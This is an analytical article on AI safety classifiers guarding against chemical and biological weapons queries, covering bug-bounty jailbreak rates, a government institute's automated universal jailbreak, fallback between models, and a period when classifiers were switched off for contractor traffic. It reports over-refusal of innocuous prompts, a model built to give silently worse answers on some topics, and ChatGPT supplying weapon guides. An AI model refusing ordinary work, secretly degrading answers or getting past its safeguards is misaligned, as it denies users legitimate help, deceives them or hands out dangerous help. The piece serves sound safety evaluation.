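On stored attacks, combining the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier let fewer attacks through than using either alone, and fewer than combining two ordinary classifiers. The probe's scores also agreed less closely with the Haiku classifier's than the two ordinary classifiers' scores agreed with each other, which suggests that the probe picks up different signs of harm. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for this comparison on the same attacks they used to measure success, which inflates the result. But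 equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier, so the effect is probably small.

Most of the reduction in compute comes from the first stage. In an earlier cascade without a probe, the first stage was a language model that used about a third as much compute as the second, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the second classifier on everything takes 100 units of compute, that cascade takes $33 + 10 = 43$ units. A cascade with a probe that uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% takes about 5.5 units, roughly an eighth as much, which matches the reduction in the paper.

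### Four systems compared

For each system, testers again tried to get answers to eight CBRN questions. A high-risk finding is an attack that gets passing answers to more than five of the questions. "Last generation" means a newer build of the two-classifier design, without the prototype's extreme refusal rate.

| System | Guarded model | Computing cost | Traffic refused | Attempts | High-risk findings | Findings per 1,000 attempts |
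|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

Four of the 13 findings against the last generation were universal, meaning they got passing answers to all eight questions. These four took an average of 27 hours to discover. The exchange classifier had one universal jailbreak, which took 100 hours to find, and bounty testers found none in the two cascades.

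The clearest result is that the classifiers now need less computation. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary of the paper, reports that they add about 1% to the computation needed to run the model.

The fall in refusals is smaller than the summary suggests. Anthropic describes the 0.05% rate as an 87% drop, but this compares it with the 0.38-point increase in the 2025 test, which used a sample of 5,000 conversations and different rules. Compared with the last generation in the table, the drop is about a third, and the production system refuses more traffic than either of the two systems before it. The production figure also comes from a month-long trial on real traffic in December 2025, while the others come from the first week after each system's release.

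These percentages are shares of all traffic, including any real attempts to get weapons information. The share of harmless requests that the production system stops is therefore, if anything, somewhat lower than 0.05%.

### One finding in 198,000 attempts

The production system has the lowest rate of findings, but one more finding would have doubled its rate to 0.0101 per thousand attempts, higher than the rates of both the exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 findings on average, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none.

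The evidence is better for the three newer systems combined, which had 8 findings in 993,000 attempts, or 0.0081 per thousand. If all four systems were equally vulnerable, the newer ones would do this well or better about 4% of the time. The newer systems are therefore fairly likely to be harder to beat than the last generation, but we can't tell from these numbers which of the three is best. Both calculations treat the findings as independent, which they may not be, since a tester who has found one attack can adapt it into another.

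The number of attempts is also a poor measure of effort. The production system's testers made 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or nearly two a minute. Sending thousands of slight variations on one idea adds many attempts but few ideas, which lowers the rate of findings per attempt. The paper also compares how long the quickest finding took for each system, and the production system did best, at 30 hours. But the production system had only one finding, and a system with 13 is more likely to have a quick one among them.

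The test conditions also changed. For the two cascades, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers the old questions and rubrics to practise on. These changes, except perhaps the new questions, should have helped testers find more attacks. But Anthropic also cut the reward for attacks that worked on fewer questions, which may have discouraged testers from reporting one that worked on six of the eight, though it would have counted as high-risk.

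The guarded models differed too. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because most of the protection against attacks comes from the classifiers. In the 2025 replay, safety training alone lowered the attack success rate only from 16% to 14%, which supports their view. But the newer models had different safety training, and nobody has repeated the replay with them.

Some successful attacks may also be less useful to an attacker than their scores suggest. The researchers tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4 with a set of very hard science questions, and its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. An attacker who gets past the classifier may therefore receive a detailed but wrong answer. However, the large gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a third that reduces accuracy less.

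Anthropic built these systems, chose the questions, graded the answers and published the results. It also paid outsiders to try to break the systems, which partly offsets this lack of independence. But a bounty's results depend on who takes part. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that expert testers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks in the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. The table doesn't include these jailbreaks. The paper also doesn't report whether the same experts tested the production system, so the absence of a universal jailbreak there may partly reflect who tested it.

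### Tests by government institutes

Anthropic reports in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each evaluated several versions of its classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before their release. NIST, the US standards agency, confirms that CAISI worked with Anthropic to identify security problems. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies of AISI describes finding and reporting a number of attacks on the classifiers and working with Anthropic to fix them.

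Such fixes depend on the developer. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that has also tested versions of Anthropic's system. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he complains that AI companies in general listen to outside testers but dispute how serious their findings are and decide for themselves when to act.

AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, reports universal jailbreaks in every system the institute had tested. But experts needed about forty times as long to find one for biological misuse in the newer of two models released six months apart. Davies says the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models. AISI doesn't name the two models, so the improvement can't be credited to any particular kind of classifier.

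In February 2026, AISI published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which reports that a fully automated method produced a universal jailbreak against Anthropic's classifiers. On unseen biological-misuse questions, the guarded model's average rubric score rose from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% with further prompting. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met its bug bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak. The method also defeated OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5.

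Few people could have done this at the time. AISI took months to develop the method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. The method also took about 660,000 queries, nearly as many as all the last generation's bounty testers sent in total, from accounts that were exempt from banning. AISI expects that an ordinary account would have been banned for triggering the classifier so often, and recommends that companies look for suspicious patterns across many exchanges instead of judging each one alone. Both companies have since added protections against the method.

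AISI doesn't specify which version of the classifiers it defeated, so the result may not apply to the production system. The AISI blog announced no further test of Anthropic's classifiers between then and October 2026. In June, the programmer Simon Willison noted that Anthropic still claimed nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Claude Mythos. The US government had ordered a suspension of access because of what the company called "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" (quoted in Willison, 2026). That jailbreak may have had nothing to do with CBRN weapons.

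## Deployed systems, what follows a stop and who is wrongly stopped

A company running a live service has to decide what to send when a classifier stops an answer, and what to do about a user who keeps triggering the classifier. Anthropic describes its choices in instructions for developers and users.

### Which models have which classifiers

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists six models with classifiers that can decline a request, including Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. A refusal can arrive before the model has written anything or partway through a streamed answer. The classifiers also check everything the model reads. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns that a web search result or a file can trigger a block, even if the user typed nothing suspicious.

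More capable models have stricter rules. Fable 5 blocks much of what Anthropic calls dual-use biology, which is work such as virology and toxicology that could serve either medicine or weapons. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 has looser rules because it is less capable at long research projects, and Opus 5.5 has rules similar to Fable 5's. The same half-written answer about virology could therefore continue on one model and stop on another without either classifier making a mistake.

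The refusal usually names one of five policy areas: cybersecurity, biology, development of competing language models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and general harms. There is no separate area for chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's help page groups chemistry requests with biology, and a stopped answer about nuclear weapons would presumably count as a general harm.

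### What arrives instead of the answer

A developer's program receives a refusal with the status code for success and a field that marks it as a refusal. Software that checks only for error codes would miss the refusal and might present a fragment as a finished answer.

If the classifier stops the model before it writes anything, the response is empty. If it stops the model midway, the program has already received the first part of the answer. Anthropic tells developers to discard this text but can't make them, and it charges for the text at the normal rate. The documentation doesn't include a figure for how much text the program usually receives before a stop.

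The developer also has to clean up the conversation history, which the program sends back to the model with each new message. Anthropic warns that the refusals will continue until the developer removes or rewords the message that caused the stop, or clears the history.

A service can also hand the request to a less capable model, which Anthropic calls fallback. Developers have to turn this on themselves. If they let Anthropic's servers handle the switch, the fate of a partial response depends on whether they are streaming:

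| | Streaming on | Streaming off |
|---|---|---|
| Text from the first model | The developer keeps it | The server leaves it out |
| What the second model does | Continues from that text | Answers without seeing it |

Suppose a classifier in the reading app stops the first model just after "The murderer is the gardener". With streaming on, the second model receives those words and continues from there. With streaming off, the user sees only the second model's answer, which may not name anyone.

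Having a second model continue the partial response makes sense after a false alarm, because the user gets one answer without starting again. After a correct stop, it could defeat the purpose of switching models. Anthropic sends biology requests to a weaker model because that model can give less help to someone planning an attack. But if the first model has already written the part that only it could supply, the second may only have to add the easy remainder. The second model also has safeguards and may refuse. Testers would have to grade the combined answer to find out how well this works, since each model's part might look harmless alone.

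The partial text also stays in the history after this kind of fallback, because Anthropic tells developers to send it back on the next turn. For about an hour, the server tries to send later messages in the conversation directly to the second model.

In Anthropic's own apps, fallback to a weaker model is on by default. The user sees a notice that the model has changed, and a label shows which model wrote the answer. The rest of the conversation stays on the weaker model unless the user switches back. If the user has turned fallback off, the conversation pauses instead, and they can edit the message or send it to another model. The help pages don't specify whether a partial response stays on the screen. With the older Sonnet 4.5, users had to switch models themselves. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's safety filters* suggested continuing with Sonnet 4 or rewording the question.

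Anthropic designed Fable 5, launched in June 2026, to give worse answers to some requests about building advanced language models without telling the user. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics objected so strongly that the company quickly switched to a visible fallback. A notice lets honest users judge the answer they receive and report mistakes, but it also lets attackers learn which wording the classifier caught.

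### What can still be done after a partial response

Once someone has saved a partial response, the service can only influence what that person gets next. The most direct way is to ban the account, which can interrupt someone who is collecting partial responses on one topic.

A provider can also ban an account based on evidence that no single answer contains. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) covers misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* describes scientists who got around the company's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. In May, one of them asked Claude to help with a grant application for experiments on a virus. Anthropic banned accounts associated with the research, although it was uncertain what the scientists intended.

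A grant application might contain nothing that an output classifier should stop. In this case, the signs of trouble were the user's location and the attempt to hide the purpose of the work. Bans are also limited here, since people who can get around a regional block may be able to open new accounts.

Anthropic also charges for biology refusals even when the model has written nothing, which it says is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. The charge is probably a weak deterrent. AISI's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers took about 660,000 queries. If each query had 400 tokens and cost $8 per million tokens, the starting price in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the input would cost about $2,100. Longer prompts would cost more, but the threat of a ban would matter more to a well-funded attacker.

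A company that reviews conversations later can find harmful partial responses that the classifier flagged too late, or harmful answers that it missed. The company can then ban the user or retrain the classifier. These reviews require a record of what the user and the model wrote.

Vetted access gives selected researchers looser restrictions before they ask anything. Organisations doing legitimate life-science research can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the company is also working with the US government on access to its most capable class of models for life-science professionals. Without this kind of access, researchers in biology and chemistry are limited to Opus models for professional work. Checking applicants can establish who will use the information and for what, which a classifier can't determine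 from the text.

### Complaints about blocked questions

Fable 5 launched with classifiers that blocked almost all biology. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned that the model would redirect questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Understanding AI said the filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model. One of the questions it tried was "What is protein?"

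Some complaints had nothing to do with dangerous subjects. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes a programmer who said the classifier switched him to another model at the start of almost every session, including one where he had typed only "hello!". Other users reported trouble editing a security specialist's CV, or asked Anthropic to allow Fable 5 for laboratory management software unrelated to research.

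The programmer blamed the input classifier, which had his complete prompt, so waiting for more of the answer would not have helped him. A better streaming classifier can reduce the false alarms caused by unfinished text, but it can't fix a rule that covers nearly all of biology or an input classifier that rejects a greeting.

In August, Anthropic narrowed the rule. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in more detail, asked experts for comments, then updated the training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic doesn't say how many fallbacks there were, or estimate how many of the remaining ones are mistakes.

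The company defends the original rule by saying that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months, and that the possible harm from misuse was too great to launch with a weaker filter. This choice benefited people who didn't need help with biology, but those who did had to use a weaker model.

### When a correct stop blocks legitimate work

Many researchers still can't use Fable 5 for their work, and a more accurate classifier would not change this. Anthropic counts a stop as a false positive if the content was outside the range the classifier is supposed to block, and dual-use biology is inside that range. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. If the classifier blocks a vaccine researcher's question about this, the stop is not a false positive, even though the researcher meant no harm.

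Anthropic charges for biology refusals partly because it measures few false positives there, yet it also says that Fable 5 isn't suitable for professional biology. The low false-positive rate and the unsuitability can both be true if most of the blocked scientists were asking about restricted subjects.

The classifier also deliberately stops some text outside that range. Anthropic describes a safety margin of requests that are very likely harmless but close enough to restricted content that the classifier blocks them as a precaution. A better classifier could shrink this margin, but the vaccine researcher would still need a different rule or verified access.

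### What a rate of 0.05% means

The production system that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.05% of traffic in its month-long trial. For a million queries, this comes to

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0005 = 500 \text{ stops}.$$

The rate doesn't show how many of the 500 stops were mistakes, because that depends on how many harmful queries were in the traffic. In the invented examples below, the classifier catches 90% of harmful queries and makes 500 stops in total.

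| Harmful queries per million | Correct stops | Mistaken stops | Share of stops that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 491 | 98% |
| 100 | 90 | 410 | 82% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 10% |

To find out which row is closest to the truth, a reviewer would have to judge a sample of the stopped exchanges against the rules. The result would still depend on whether the reviewer counted a vaccine researcher's blocked question as a mistake.

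In its summary, Anthropic calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, although it is a share of all traffic.

An average refusal rate also hides how unevenly refusals are spread among users. If 1% of the million queries concern biology or chemistry, and all 500 stops fall on those 10,000 queries, people asking about these subjects would face a refusal rate of 5%, a hundred times the average. A researcher who sent 40 such queries a day would lose about two answers daily, while most other users would never notice the classifier.

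The 0.05% also can't be applied to Fable 5, which has broader rules.

### Answers that ChatGPT gave

According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, the Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that hundreds of users had asked OpenAI's ChatGPT since the previous summer how to make poisons or build biological weapons. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees said even high-school biology students could follow.

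OpenAI rated GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards, but reportedly lowered the rating that autumn. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals could block health researchers. OpenAI suspended the accounts of the users involved but did not report any incidents to the authorities, and the law did not require it to.

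The employees judged how easy the guides were to follow, but carrying them out may be much harder, as Hong and colleagues' trial with novices suggests. The Decoder also leaves open whether chatbots create a new risk or mainly make existing information easier to find.

The Decoder doesn't mention whether a classifier checked these answers while ChatGPT was writing them. But it reports that users received whole guides, and that people inside the company disagreed about how often to refuse. Even a classifier that recognised the harm at the first possible token would have helped only if OpenAI's rules required it to stop such answers.

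### 133 million exchanges without the classifiers

Anthropic disclosed a different kind of gap in its August 2026 Risk Report. Its biological classifiers had not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026. The disclosure is in section 4.5.8.2.2, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

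Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that about 50,000 contractors had access to the models without these filters. They produced around 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,660 each, and most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside companies had vetted the contractors, but many of those companies could not have screened out even a person with basic technical training who wanted to make a known weapon. Anthropic wrote that such a person could probably have got a job at one of them.

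The cause was a setting meant for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged exchanges. Companies need some such exemptions, for example so their own testers can study what a model knows. *CB Threat Models*, by hugobowne, lists access controls on exemptions among the safeguards for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model. In the contractors' case, the exemption covered tens of thousands of people outside the company.

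Because the raw transcripts still existed, Anthropic could search them later. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message that people had sent and marked 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these. All but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate attempts to test the models' defences.

The small number is reassuring, but according to Constantin, Sonnet 5 read only the prompts, not the models' answers. It could therefore have missed harmful answers to requests that looked harmless or were written in code.

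Judging prefixes better would not have protected these exchanges, because the classifiers never received them. Published attack and refusal rates don't reveal this kind of failure, since they cover only the traffic that a classifier checks. thezvi notes that Anthropic worried mainly about the likelihood of other, similar mistakes. He adds that if someone claimed to have got around the classifiers, he would think it quite likely that they had bypassed them entirely instead of finding a jailbreak.

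The same Risk Report gives a smaller example, in which a few contractors found a way to get a key that gave them unrestricted conversations with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reviewed the logs of those conversations and judged the risk to be low.
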